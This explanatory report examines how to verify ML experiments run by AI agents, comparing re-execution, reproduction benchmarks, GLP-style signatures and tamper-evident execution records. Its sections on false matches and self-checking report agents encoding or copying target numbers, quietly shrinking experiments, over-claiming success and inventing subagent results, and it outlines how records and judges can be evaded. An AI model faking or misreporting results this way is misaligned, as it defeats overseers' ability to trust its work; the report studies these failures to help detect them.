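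| Scale down | Both methods with a smaller model, less data or fewer steps | The method helps at the smaller size | Whether it helps at full size, and whether the reported run took place |

Re-running the evaluation usually takes the least compute. It would expose a made-up accuracy, but not that the model was trained on the test questions. Evaluation results can also vary with the setup. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that one language model's accuracy moved by up to nine percentage points when researchers changed the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU. The engineer should keep all three the same and re-evaluate the baseline too.

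A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through training. Continuing exactly from there also requires the training program's internal state and its position in the data. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a test for this. Before starting their measurements, the researchers ran the same continuation twice from early, middle and late checkpoints and required the results to match bit for bit.

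Continuations from one checkpoint share most of their history, so they probably vary less than complete training runs. Coakley and Gundersen's results are consistent with this. One image model had a standard deviation of 1.16 points on Oxford Flowers when it started from random weights and 0.18 with pretrained weights, although the pretrained version was also nearly perfect, which left little room for variation. If the engineer used the spread among continuations as s, her tolerance for a complete re-run could be much too narrow.

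Repeating a segment of training works best when training is deterministic, because the evaluator can check whether the result exactly matches the next saved checkpoint. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of Open-1B's training, and outsiders can replay any step on a single ordinary computer. The full run had about 81,000 steps, too many for one computer to replay, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps. A few checks would catch widespread cheating but could easily miss a small change. If someone had tampered with ten steps, 100 steps chosen at random would include one of them only about 1% of the time. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few examples in the training data can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

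A scaled-down experiment is the only one of the four options that tests the method afresh, and it may need little enough compute to repeat with many seeds. But the gain may disappear at full size, and the engineer's estimate of the variation may not hold there either. Coakley and Gundersen found no consistent relationship between the size of an image model and how much its results varied. For a month-long run, she could compare both methods at small scale, re-evaluate the full-size models, and rerun a few randomly chosen training segments. She would still have no estimate of how much the full-size gain depends on the seed, because that would require training the full-size models again.

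## Can AI agents do the re-running?

AI agents can repeat some experiments for a few dollars each. But they fail on many others even when the code and data are available, and a few fake matching results. They seem to do much better when they can run the original code than when they must rebuild the experiment from a written description. The engineer has her agent's code, so she could ask a second agent to repeat the runs of the new method and the baseline, but she would need to know how far to trust its report.

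### The ICML 2026 reproduction effort

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, invited the public to reproduce the papers accepted at ICML that year. Participants used coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. The effort lasted 19 days and ended on August 2.

According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) covers 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks, which are public records of the agents' work on 2,226 papers. An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 (12%) counted as fully reproduced. At least one claim was false or disputed in 23%, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 (11%). These groups overlap. Participants chose which papers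 to test, so the percentages may not hold for the rest of the conference.

The summary also lists 35,908 claims, which would be 16 per paper and looks too high. An unofficial recount, posted in reply to the second-place participant, ProCreations, found that the two leaders averaged 5.3 and 5.5 claims per logbook. Dividing 35,908 by the number of logbooks also gives 5.3, so the total probably counts a claim once for each logbook that tested it.

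Under the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), agents had to test each of a paper's major claims separately and attempt their own version of the code if the authors had released none. The logbook recorded the exact commands and their output. Agents had to run at least one substantial experiment for each empirical claim unless this was infeasible, in which case they could run a small "toy" experiment and label it as such.

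A language model called GLM-5.2 judged every logbook. Under Hugging Face's rules, participants earned two points for each claim they fully reproduced or fully falsified, one for a toy-scale reproduction, and nothing otherwise. This gave them no incentive to side with the paper, but it did encourage firm verdicts, because an honest "inconclusive" scored zero. The organisers themselves checked the prizewinners. Participants had to submit their agents' full session records only for two special prizes, so the judge could award points without seeing everything the agent had done.

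Free computing was scarce. Hugging Face said the first 750 participants to apply could each get $20 of GPU credit, and the organisers' page reported on July 17, two days after the start, that all the places were taken. Companies that could afford to run a large model for weeks were usually the papers' authors rather than participants.

Some toy runs had little to do with the paper. One ICML paper compared the orders in which a diffusion language model, which can fill in a text's words in any order, might generate its answer. JIghomena (2026), in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, instead gave five maths problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model that writes from left to right, and it solved four. The participant estimated that toy-scale reproductions would earn five points, but this was not the judge's verdict. For another paper, JIghomena defended a similar shortcut as a "faithful"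 substitute because it needed no GPU and no access to the model's weights.

The rules also let participants replace an expensive commercial model with a comparable open one and still claim a full reproduction, as long as they documented the change and the model was not the paper's own contribution. This made many papers affordable to test, but it also changed the experiment. Angermeir and colleagues had found that a prompting method could lose its advantage when they used a different version of the same commercial model.

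Even so, the effort found real errors. According to the Plushcap summary, they included a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code trained the model towards a different objective from the one in its theory. In another paper, padding, the filler added to make texts equally long, had distorted the evaluation. Short runs had missed some counterexamples that appeared only in long experiments. Several authors confirmed findings about their papers and began corrections.

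### Running the code or rebuilding the experiment

Running someone's code and rebuilding an experiment from a paper are different skills, and the older benchmarks tested them separately. CORE-Bench (2024) gave agents the code of papers already known to be reproducible and asked them to recover the results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated it.

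PaperBench (Starace et al., 2025), from OpenAI, required agents to rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the papers' code. A language model graded their work on 8,316 small tasks that the researchers had defined with the papers' authors. An agent could therefore earn credit for correct parts of an experiment without obtaining the paper's main result.

RECLAIM tested both skills on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the reported experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the central claim. They set in advance how close the agent had to get to the reported result and how much GPU time it could use. One paper, for instance, proposed a way to adapt models that link images and text, and reported an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard image dataset. To succeed, an agent had to reproduce that accuracy, within the tolerance, in an experiment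 it ran itself.

The researchers divided the papers by what the authors had released. Each of four agents then attempted each paper once.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code or evaluate the model | 14 of 34 papers (41%) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then evaluate it | 9 of 33 papers (27%) |
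| No code, but public data | Write the code from the paper | 5 of 33 papers (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had the best results in the first two rows, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best without code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 41% with everything released to 12% with no code, a drop too large to be due to chance. The difference between its results in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, given so few papers.

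Altogether, the agents reproduced the target result in 73 of 400 attempts. An attempt cost $12.21 on average, mostly for GPU time, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66, counting failures. These rates probably understate what the strongest systems could do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. But all four models tested are newer than the papers and may have been trained on the released code, which would inflate their scores.

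More computing time would not have helped much. The agents used 1,888 of the 10,208 GPU-hours they were allowed, and failed attempts stopped after using 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 papers with the largest budget, 96 hours each, the agents succeeded in one of 48 attempts and used 6% of the available time. At the study's price of $2 an hour, the average attempt cost less than $10. A $20 credit like the one at ICML would have covered a typical attempt, but not a fair test of a paper with expensive experiments.

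A language model assigned a main outcome to most of the attempts based on their records. The table counts these outcomes. Its number of successes differs by one from the auditor's count of 73 because the labels came from a separate process.

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran a faithful experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
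| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released model or other material | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number supplied with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Agents ran the authors' main script in 58 of the 73 successes and 160 of the 299 labelled failures. When successful agents had to write code themselves, they compared a finished component with a figure in the paper before running the whole experiment. Failed agents often skipped this check, which is an obvious requirement for an agent that rebuilds a method.

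The engineer's second agent would have an easier job. It could use the original code, packages and type of machine. Several RECLAIM attempts failed because packages were unavailable for the processors on the researchers' cluster. The agent could also ask for files that a paper's authors might never have released. Its success rate should therefore be higher than 41%, but RECLAIM doesn't show how much higher.

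### Reproducing a table with a script

Agents did better in a study with more carefully chosen artifacts. In *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, Baek and Pradel (2026) built Artisan, an agent that takes a software engineering paper and its artifact and tries to write a script that reproduces one of the paper's tables. Anyone can read the script and rerun it without the agent, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

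Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Artisan reproduced 44 of 60 tables, while an ordinary coding agent with the same model reproduced 14. Artisan took an average of 48 minutes per table, including the time to run the experiments, and each table cost $0.45 in language-model calls. Even several tables per paper would take far less time than the 13 hours that SC21 evaluators spent on an artifact, although those evaluators had other things to check and often needed much larger machines.

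The 60 tables were favourable cases. Baek and Pradel started with 114 papers whose artifacts had the Available and Reusable badges, then excluded those that needed GPUs, commercial models or too much time. One of the two researchers tried to reproduce the rest by hand, spending up to eight hours on each paper, and they kept only the 23 papers with at least one reproducible table. They also removed results that varied from run to run. Artisan's 73% is therefore its success rate on stable results that a person had already shown to be reproducible, and it is only weak evidence of how well Artisan would reproduce results that require training a neural network.

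Of the 44 successful scripts, 20 skipped slow parts of the experiment and started from raw data saved in the artifact. Baek and Pradel accept this as "last-mile" reproduction, since repeating everything might take hundreds of hours. Such a script confirms that the published table follows from the saved data. But if the engineer's agent had made up its log files, a script that calculated the accuracy from those logs would reproduce the false result.

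The work also uncovered 20 previously unknown errors in papers or artifacts. One artifact was supposed to correct its p-values for the number of tests, but its code saved them before applying the correction. When Artisan learned that its numbers didn't match the paper, it inspected the code and added the correction. The paper's table was right, so the error was in the published code, and someone who only checked whether the script ran would have missed it.

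### Deciding which badge to award

Matching a table is only part of an evaluation committee's job. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ArtifactCopilot, an agent that reviews a whole artifact and recommends the Available, Functional or Reusable badge, but not the Reproduced badge.

ACM's definitions don't specify exactly what an evaluator should check, so the researchers first drafted a detailed scoring guide from ACM's policy and recent conference guidelines, then revised it after interviewing 20 people with experience of artifacts. Two of the researchers used the guide to review 24 artifacts independently and chose the same badge for only 13. They disagreed, for example, on whether the Functional badge requires a full reproduction, and on whether a demonstration supplied by the authors proves that an artifact is reusable. After the team clarified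 the guide, the two agreed on all 24, though by then they had discussed the difficult cases.

The final guide separates harmless repairs from changes to the experiment. An evaluator may install a missing package or correct a file path. If she has to change the algorithm, the model or the way the experiment calculates its results, the artifact can't earn the Functional badge. She also has to produce some valid output by running the code herself, because results saved in the package don't count.

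ArtifactCopilot recommended the same badge as human reviewers for 70.56% of 60 artifacts from recent conferences, averaged over three rounds, which was the best result among the agents tested. Three general coding agents also agreed with the human decisions more often when they used the guide than when they used ACM's policy alone, by between 11 and 28 percentage points.

An agent that gets about three in ten badges wrong should not award them unsupervised. It may still save evaluators time by installing the software and collecting the evidence. Eight researchers who tried ArtifactCopilot's reports found evidence more easily and felt more confident in their reviews, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made better decisions.

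### How agents produce false matches

An agent asked to reproduce a number can copy it instead. While developing Artisan, Baek and Pradel gave an agent the table it was supposed to reproduce and told it not to write the numbers directly into its script. The agent stored the table in an encoded form and had the script decode and print it. The researchers then replaced the digits in the target table with question marks.

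Two judges check the scripts that Artisan submits. The output judge is an ordinary program that runs the script in a fresh environment and compares the numbers with the hidden table. If only some match, it shows the agent which ones were right but doesn't reveal the others. The output judge catches scripts that crash or calculate the wrong values, but a script can still pass by copying a results file that the authors left in the artifact.

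The method judge, a language model, therefore reads the script to see where the numbers come from. It accepts a full or last-mile reproduction and sends a copied result back to the agent. With the judge on, two of Artisan's 60 final scripts copied their results. When Baek and Pradel switched it off, 21 did, and genuine reproductions fell from 44 to 27. In a separate test, the judge recognised 27 of 30 copying scripts and wrongly flagged two of 60 genuine ones. It was worse at identifying how much of an experiment a script had repeated, and classified 11 of 30 last-mile reproductions as full ones.

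Changing the experiment is harder to detect, because the numbers may come from a real run. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes agents that quietly reduced the dataset, shortened the training or replaced a failed component with a function that looked up the answer. The code then ran, but it no longer tested the original paper's method. If the engineer's second agent ran out of memory, it might train on a tenth of the data, find a gain of 1.1 points and report that the result had held up.

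Artisan's way of learning from its mistakes is risky when the published result is in doubt. There are often several reasonable ways to prepare data or calculate a score, and an agent told only that its number is wrong can try them one after another until it finds the published number. In doing so, it may recreate the same selective analysis that produced a false claim. The method is a good way to debug an artifact when the result is known to be right, as it was for Artisan's tables.

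Agents' own reports don't reliably reveal these problems. In RECLAIM, agents claimed success in 128 attempts, but the auditor confirmed only 73 reproductions. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest agent, claimed 43 successes, while the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed too few, reporting 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

The auditor was a language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It treated the agent's report as unproven, traced each number to the run that produced it and recalculated scores from the saved output where necessary. A copied or hard-coded number reduced the score to zero. The auditor didn't repeat the experiments, so it depended on the agent to have saved enough evidence.

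Human graders scored the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor agreed with them on which runs had succeeded with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the humans had also confirmed 73 runs, about 60 would have been accepted by both, and each side would have accepted about 13 that the other rejected. This seems accurate enough for comparing agents, but not for making an important decision about one experiment.

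Judges that read only the final paper are much less reliable. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of AI-Researcher, a system that writes research papers. Language models rated between 14% and 82% of its papers comparable to human work, depending on the model. In another study they cite, automated reviewers accepted ten of 45 papers by AI research systems, but 59% of human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims.

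A perfect score can also be misleading if the agent helps choose the targets it is scored on. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had agents turn a paper's claims into a list of targets and record evidence for each one. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of the study, the agents matched all 158 targets in 12 runs over four papers. But across repeated runs, they divided the same paper into different targets and came closer to the published numbers in some cases than in others. The method is good for keeping an agent on task, but four papers are too few to compare its perfect record with the 15% in RECLAIM.

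Weak judges could become a bigger problem as developers use them to train agents. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to replicate papers, using an automated judge's score as the reward. They report that the judge's scores agree with human assessments. Still, if the judge sometimes accepts a poor match, training may teach the agent to produce poor matches more often.

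### What a failed reproduction proves

The ICML effort shows how two agents can reach opposite conclusions without either making up its results. The recount posted under ProCreations's message found 405 claims, from 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Other agents had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified.

One of these was a mathematical result that was supposed to hold for parameter values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested exactly 2/3, with 60 values of a second parameter, and found that the result failed. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, where the result held. It also tried 0.66 and saw a discrepancy, but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its conclusion. Going by the recount's description,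 the falsification is more convincing, since one valid counterexample is enough to refute a general claim and the other agent had seen a discrepancy near the same point.

Majority voting would be a poor way to settle such cases, because five agents that had tested only the easy values would have outvoted the one that tested the difficult value. Someone has to compare what the agents did and, if necessary, run an experiment to distinguish between their explanations. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the ICML organisers rechecked every claimed falsification, and some were wrong, according to the Plushcap summary.

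A failed reproduction is also ambiguous when only one agent has tried. In 76 RECLAIM attempts, the agent ran a faithful experiment and still missed the target. Nobody had reproduced those papers by hand on the same machines, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake, the paper was wrong, or a different seed or different hardware had moved the result outside the tolerance.

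The engineer learns little from a failed re-run if her second agent often fails to reproduce correct results. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 agent-run experiments have correct results, and that the second agent confirms 41% of these, the best rate in RECLAIM, and mistakenly confirms 5% of the 200 incorrect ones. It will confirm 328 correct results and ten incorrect ones, so 97% of the results it confirms are correct. It will fail to confirm 472 correct results and 190 incorrect ones, so an unconfirmed result has a 71% chance of being correct, only slightly less than the 80% chance it had before the re-run.

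If the second agent could confirm 95% of the correct results, its failures would be much more informative. It would fail on only 40 correct results and the same 190 incorrect ones, so a result it couldn't reproduce would have a 17% chance of being correct. Copying, by contrast, makes successes less informative. An agent that confirmed 41% of the correct results but also 30% of the incorrect ones would be right about only 85% of the results it confirmed.

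The engineer could estimate these rates by giving the second agent some experiments that people have repeated successfully and others in which she has planted an error. Published benchmarks can't give her these rates, because her code, machines and typical mistakes will be different. Running the second agent several times would help with random failures, such as a lost connection, but not if it misunderstands the same instruction every time.

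## What does re-execution catch that a signature does not, and the reverse?

A re-run tests only whether the same code gives the same result, so even a second agent that never made a mistake would miss some faults, such as a badly tuned baseline. A person who signs for the experiment could notice the bad tuning if she looked for it, but good laboratory practice requires signers to look at less than one might expect.

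### What GLP signers have to do

A study director's work starts before the experiment. Section 58.33 of the American rules, which FDA prints beside the OECD principles, makes the director responsible for the technical conduct of the study and the interpretation of its results. The director must ensure that the study has an approved protocol, or written plan, and that the staff follow it, record and verify the data accurately, note unforeseen events that could affect the study, and archive the raw data. The OECD principles also require the director to ensure that the computer systems have been validated.

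At the end of the study, the director signs a final report. FDA's *Records and Reports* lists what it must contain, including the protocol and any changes to it, the calculations, signed reports from the individual scientists, and every circumstance that may have affected the quality of the data. Section 58.185 of the American rules requires the director only to sign and date the report, while the OECD also requires the director to explicitly accept responsibility for the data.

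Section 58.35 requires the quality assurance unit to inspect the study, check the report against the raw data, and determine that nobody departed from the protocol without authorisation. Paragraph (b)(6), in the text on FindLaw, also requires the unit to make sure that the report describes the methods accurately. The unit's signed statement has to give only the dates of its inspections and of its reports on them under the American rules, while the OECD statement also serves to confirm that the report reflects the raw data.

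Neither signer has to repeat the study or check all of it. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), which answers questions from regulated laboratories, says the director does not have to personally verify every observation, because the director's job is to make sure that the procedures are good enough to yield valid data.

The quality assurance unit doesn't have to check every figure either. A report on a long study could cover several hundred thousand observations, so FDA expected the unit to trace a random sample of the results back to the raw data. FDA set no minimum accuracy for the sample. It also didn't expect the unit to redo the calculations, because the scientists who contributed to the report would already have checked them.

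In an agent-run experiment, the agent is the contributing scientist. Under these rules, someone could sign for the engineer's experiment without redoing the agent's calculations, and then no person would have checked them.

GLP does allow a later check. FDA said in the Federal Register (1978) that laboratories should keep samples wherever possible, so that others could confirm the recorded observations. When instruments fed measurements directly into a computer, the program counted as raw data along with the magnetic tapes or disks. By the same reasoning, a machine-learning laboratory would archive the agent's training script with its logs, and someone could re-run the script if doubts arose.

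### Records that tie a number to a run

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, argue that artifact evaluation shows whether code can produce results, but not whether it produced the numbers in the paper. An author could submit working code with plausible output and report figures from another, more favourable run. To show how little a reader can tell from the figures alone, they print two invented tables of results for a text classifier and ask which is real.

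Keita and Homan's objection applies best to the Functional and Reusable badges, since an evaluator who awards the Reproduced badge compares numbers. An exact match from a deterministic run would be strong evidence that the code produced the figure. But most re-runs only have to agree within a tolerance. If genuine runs vary by 0.6 points, an agent could write down 81.2 without finishing its experiment, and a re-run that scored 80.7 would seem to confirm it. Keita and Homan are less fair to evaluation committees when they cite the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues as finding no improvement in whether artifacts work, because the study's test did not measure that.

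Their solution is an execution record, which a program makes while the experiment runs. The program, K-Veritas, works as follows:

1. The researcher types "kveritas run" in front of the usual command.
2. K-Veritas captures everything the script prints and picks out the reported scores. It also samples processor, memory and GPU use every second.
3. It computes a hash of each source file before and after the run. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
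4. When the session ends, it combines the hashes, output and measurements into a single hash and sends only that to an outside server.
5. The server signs the hash with a key that the researcher never holds. Anyone can check the signature later.

Keita and Homan define the signature on a record R as Sign(Hash(R)). If the agent changes one digit in its saved output after the record is signed, the hash will no longer match the signed one. To get a different record accepted, somebody would have to forge a signature or find two records with the same hash, and the chance of either is practically zero.

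This guarantee covers only changes to the record, so it does not help if the record was misleading from the start. Because K-Veritas takes the scores from whatever the script prints, a script that printed "81.2" without evaluating anything would get a valid record of 81.2. The hardware measurements might reveal this, since a GPU that sat idle can't have trained a large model. But one of the published records covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, too short for K-Veritas to judge whether the hardware activity was consistent. Many other quick evaluations would also be too short.

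Keita and Homan concede that K-Veritas is vulnerable to several attacks. A researcher can run experiments without it and not report them. A script can do heavy but pointless computing and then print a chosen number, although they argue that this takes nearly as much work as real research. Someone who controls the operating system or the firmware can feed the program false readings, and someone who steals the signing key can sign anything. They also acknowledge that a valid record does not show that an experiment was well designed.

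A laboratory that runs its own agents can close some of these gaps because it controls the computers. It can send every run through the recording program and deny the agent the administrator rights needed to tamper with that program.

Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, call it the "official" implementation, and want conferences eventually to require such records for all empirical papers. Their evidence is 43 public records and an analysis of possible attacks. They do not measure how often K-Veritas would expose a fabricated run, so someone else should test it before a laboratory relies on it.

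An extension to K-Veritas also logs what agents do. The laboratory decides in advance which kinds of action to log, such as writing files, sending messages or starting another agent. K-Veritas logs each of these actions before letting it take effect. Every entry contains a hash that depends on the previous entry, so nobody can delete or reorder entries without breaking the chain.

### Eight faults compared

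The table shows how the three checks would handle eight faults that an agent-run experiment might have. The verdicts assume that the signer is honest and that someone else re-runs the original code on the original data.

| Fault | Signature | Re-execution | Execution record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | If the signer traces it to the raw data | If it is outside the tolerance | Yes, unless the script itself printed it |
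| Wrong code version | If the signer compares versions | If the versions give clearly different results | Yes |
| Broken pipeline | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Hidden unfavourable runs | If the signer can see a list of all runs | Only with new seeds | Yes, for runs made under the recorder |
| Test data leaked into training | If the signer looks for it | No | No |
| Gamed metric | If the signer looks for it | No | No |
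| Poor design | If the signer knows the subject | No | No |
| Unauthorised action during the run | If somebody notices | Rarely | Yes, if the laboratory logs that kind of action |

Suppose the agent's run scored 80.1 but the agent reported an invented score of 81.2. A signer who opened the log would see the discrepancy, but one who traced only a sample of figures might miss it. A re-run would probably score close to 80.1, which may not be far enough from 81.2 to contradict it. The execution record contains the original output, so the engineer only has to compare that with the reported score.

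The agent might also edit its script after the run and hand over the edited version. That version's hash would not match the one in the record. A re-run would reveal the switch only if the edit changed the result noticeably. A quality assurance unit is supposed to check that the report describes the methods accurately, so a thorough one could also find the switch.

Re-execution is the best check for a broken pipeline. If the training script depends on a file that the agent left on its own machine, the script will fail on a clean machine. The execution record would look normal because the original run worked. A signer would have to read the code closely to notice the dependency, and even experienced programmers overlook such problems.

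Hidden runs are harder to find. Repeating the best of ten seeds only confirms its score, so a re-run has to use new seeds. K-Veritas counts every run made under it, including failed and interrupted ones. GLP requires laboratories to keep the records of studies they abandon. A company can treat a preliminary dose-setting study as exempt from GLP but must still submit it to FDA. A laboratory could likewise require its AI agents to hand over every run, however exploratory, so that the signer would at least know how many there were.

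A re-run does not catch a data leak, because the second model trains on the same test questions. K-Veritas does not catch it either, because its designers built it not to inspect the data. A signer can catch the leak, but only by examining how the agent separated the training questions from the test questions. Putting a name to the work is not enough. Keita and Homan cite a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage errors in 294 published papers across 17 fields, all of which had named authors.

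Re-execution and signatures also both miss a gamed metric. Suppose the agent discovers that the scoring script counts blank answers as correct, and trains the model to leave hard questions blank. The script did calculate the reported accuracy, so both the re-run and the signed record will confirm it. Someone has to read the model's answers to find the problem.

An unauthorised action may not affect the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that one of their agents had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Anyone who re-ran that agent's experiments and compared the scores could easily have missed it. If the harmful action is part of the script, a re-run may repeat the damage. A log of the agent's actions is much better for detecting such behaviour, but only if somebody thought beforehand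 to include the right category of action and somebody reads the entries.

### Working code, unsound research

Kirgis and colleagues also provide good evidence on poor design, because their agents' code worked. They took research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and a separate GPU allowance. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

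The agents reviewed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing faulty GPU set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. The agents also supplied their code, including a single script that regenerated all the results. An evaluation committee would probably have been pleased with such an artifact.

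The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. In the lower-scoring paper, the agent was supposed to design a detector that would warn when new data differed from the data a model was meant for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "huge leap". Running the agent's script again would confirm the results for the signals it tried, which were never in doubt, but would not test the conclusion that no other signal would help.

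The other agent had a similar problem halfway through its work, but found it without help. It had a promising headline claim, then overturned it with a new experiment that tested a rival method with the same training budget. Re-running its earlier experiments would presumably have supported the claim.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which might have influenced the study. The engineer wants to know whether the training method works, so criticisms of its originality or the paper's readability wouldn't matter to her. But the reviewers' main complaints included hand-picked data and conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and those would matter to her a great deal.

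### What a reader can find in logs and code

Reading the work might reveal such faults even if re-running it does not. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well a language model could find faults in the work of AI scientist systems, which carry out research from idea to finished paper. The model first got only the paper, then the paper with the code and execution logs. It also had rules for recognising each kind of fault.

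| Fault | Found from the paper alone | Found with logs and code | False alarms from the paper alone | False alarms with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Selecting results after seeing them | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model was right 49% to 57.5% of the time, little better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 70% to 73.5% of the time. The improvement was largest for misused metrics, which an AI scientist system can hide by leaving less flattering scores out of the paper.

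None of this required running an experiment again. Two of the three faults, misused metrics and selected results, closely resemble the gamed metrics and hidden runs in the earlier comparison, which an exact re-run does not catch. The results also suggest that a signature is worth much less if the signer has read only the agent's report. The researchers think data leaks need even closer reading, because a checker has to trace when and how the program used each dataset.

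### The case for a person's signature

Only the signature makes a person answerable for the result. The engineer can ask the signer why the agent used this benchmark, how many other runs it did, and what would change the signer's mind. She can ask the agent the same questions, but it may invent an answer. If the method fails in the expensive run, somebody has to explain why the laboratory relied on it.

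Under GLP, the study director also approves the protocol before the study starts, whereas re-execution can begin only after the experiment is over. The director could therefore ask for a properly tuned baseline while the experiment is still easy to change.

FDA can disqualify a laboratory if it broke the rules, the breach damaged the validity of a study, and a lesser penalty would not be enough. FDA then presumes that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable too, unless someone shows that the breach did not affect them. The laboratory or the company that commissioned the study may also face criminal prosecution for submitting a false report. The Federal Register text applies these penalties to organisations rather than to the director who signed, but they give an organisation good reason to choose its signers carefully.

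Cost is probably the best reason for a regulator to prefer signatures to repetition. The president of a large contract laboratory estimated that the price of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in the three years before the FDA briefings, and blamed GLP for half of the increase. This is one businessman's guess about rules he had to follow, and FDA had no estimate of its own, but it would put the cost of GLP at about $85,000 per study, compared with another $250,000 to repeat the study. A laboratory has the same choice with a month-long training run, since a person can sign for the run without the laboratory paying for it twice.

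Agents can produce work much faster than people can read it. Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because grading in this depth takes experts days. They describe the agents' code as a sprawling set of folders. Nguyen could not quickly separate what mattered in the paper from what didn't.

Suppose the engineer's agents finish 50 experiments a week and a careful reading of each takes half a day. The laboratory would need five full-time readers to keep up. If it has only one, that person will skim. The engineer will still know from the signature whom to blame, but a signature from someone who skimmed is poor evidence that the result is right.

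GLP directors don't check everything either, but they can rely on trained staff who record the data, sign their own reports and can get into trouble themselves. Directors also control the study from beginning to end, which is why FDA does not allow two directors for one study. Someone who signs a finished experiment from an agent takes on a director's responsibility without that control.

An automated reader could reduce the work, but it would still leave far more reading than one signer can do well. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 experiments report only selected results. At the rates in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a model with the logs and code would flag 67 of those 100, and also 243 of the 900 sound ones. A person would then have to examine 310 experiments instead of 1,000 to find the 67 bad ones, and the other 33 would go unnoticed.

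### Can a model check its own work?

The engineer might instead have a second agent, built on the same model as the first, read the code and look for faults. This could formally satisfy GLP's independence requirement, since a fresh session of the model took no part in the experiment. GLP allows a quality assurance unit to belong to the same company as the people it inspects, and according to FDA, a pharmacologist from the research division could direct the unit as long as he took no other part in the studies under review.

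The GLP rule mainly guards against a conflict of interest. It works less well against shared ignorance, which is the bigger worry with two copies of one model. If the first agent wrongly believed that a way of splitting the data was safe, the second may well believe it too.

There is little direct evidence on how serious this is. In the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the lead agent delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent had been told to double-check their work, and it caught all five. So a model can catch some false reports from its subagents, at least when it has evidence to check them against.

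It was less reliable when it had to judge quality. The agents had their drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the data were hand-picked. But it mostly rated the papers a "Weak Reject", while the experts considered them clear failures, and it listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because it never saw a good paper.

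Choosing a different model does not guarantee independence. One of the outside reviewing tools was the most lenient of all and recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave its opinion too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes, including running experiments too small to support a conclusion. It did better at finding real data of the kind the question called for, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to their data. Different models therefore seem to share many weaknesses, though not all.

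Shared weaknesses matter most when the engineer adds more checkers. Suppose 100 experiments contain a fault and one checker misses 20 of them. A second, equally good checker whose misses are independent will miss 20% of those 20, leaving four. Now suppose the checkers are copies of one model that never detects 15 of those 20 faults. The first checker still misses 20, but every additional copy will miss the same 15.

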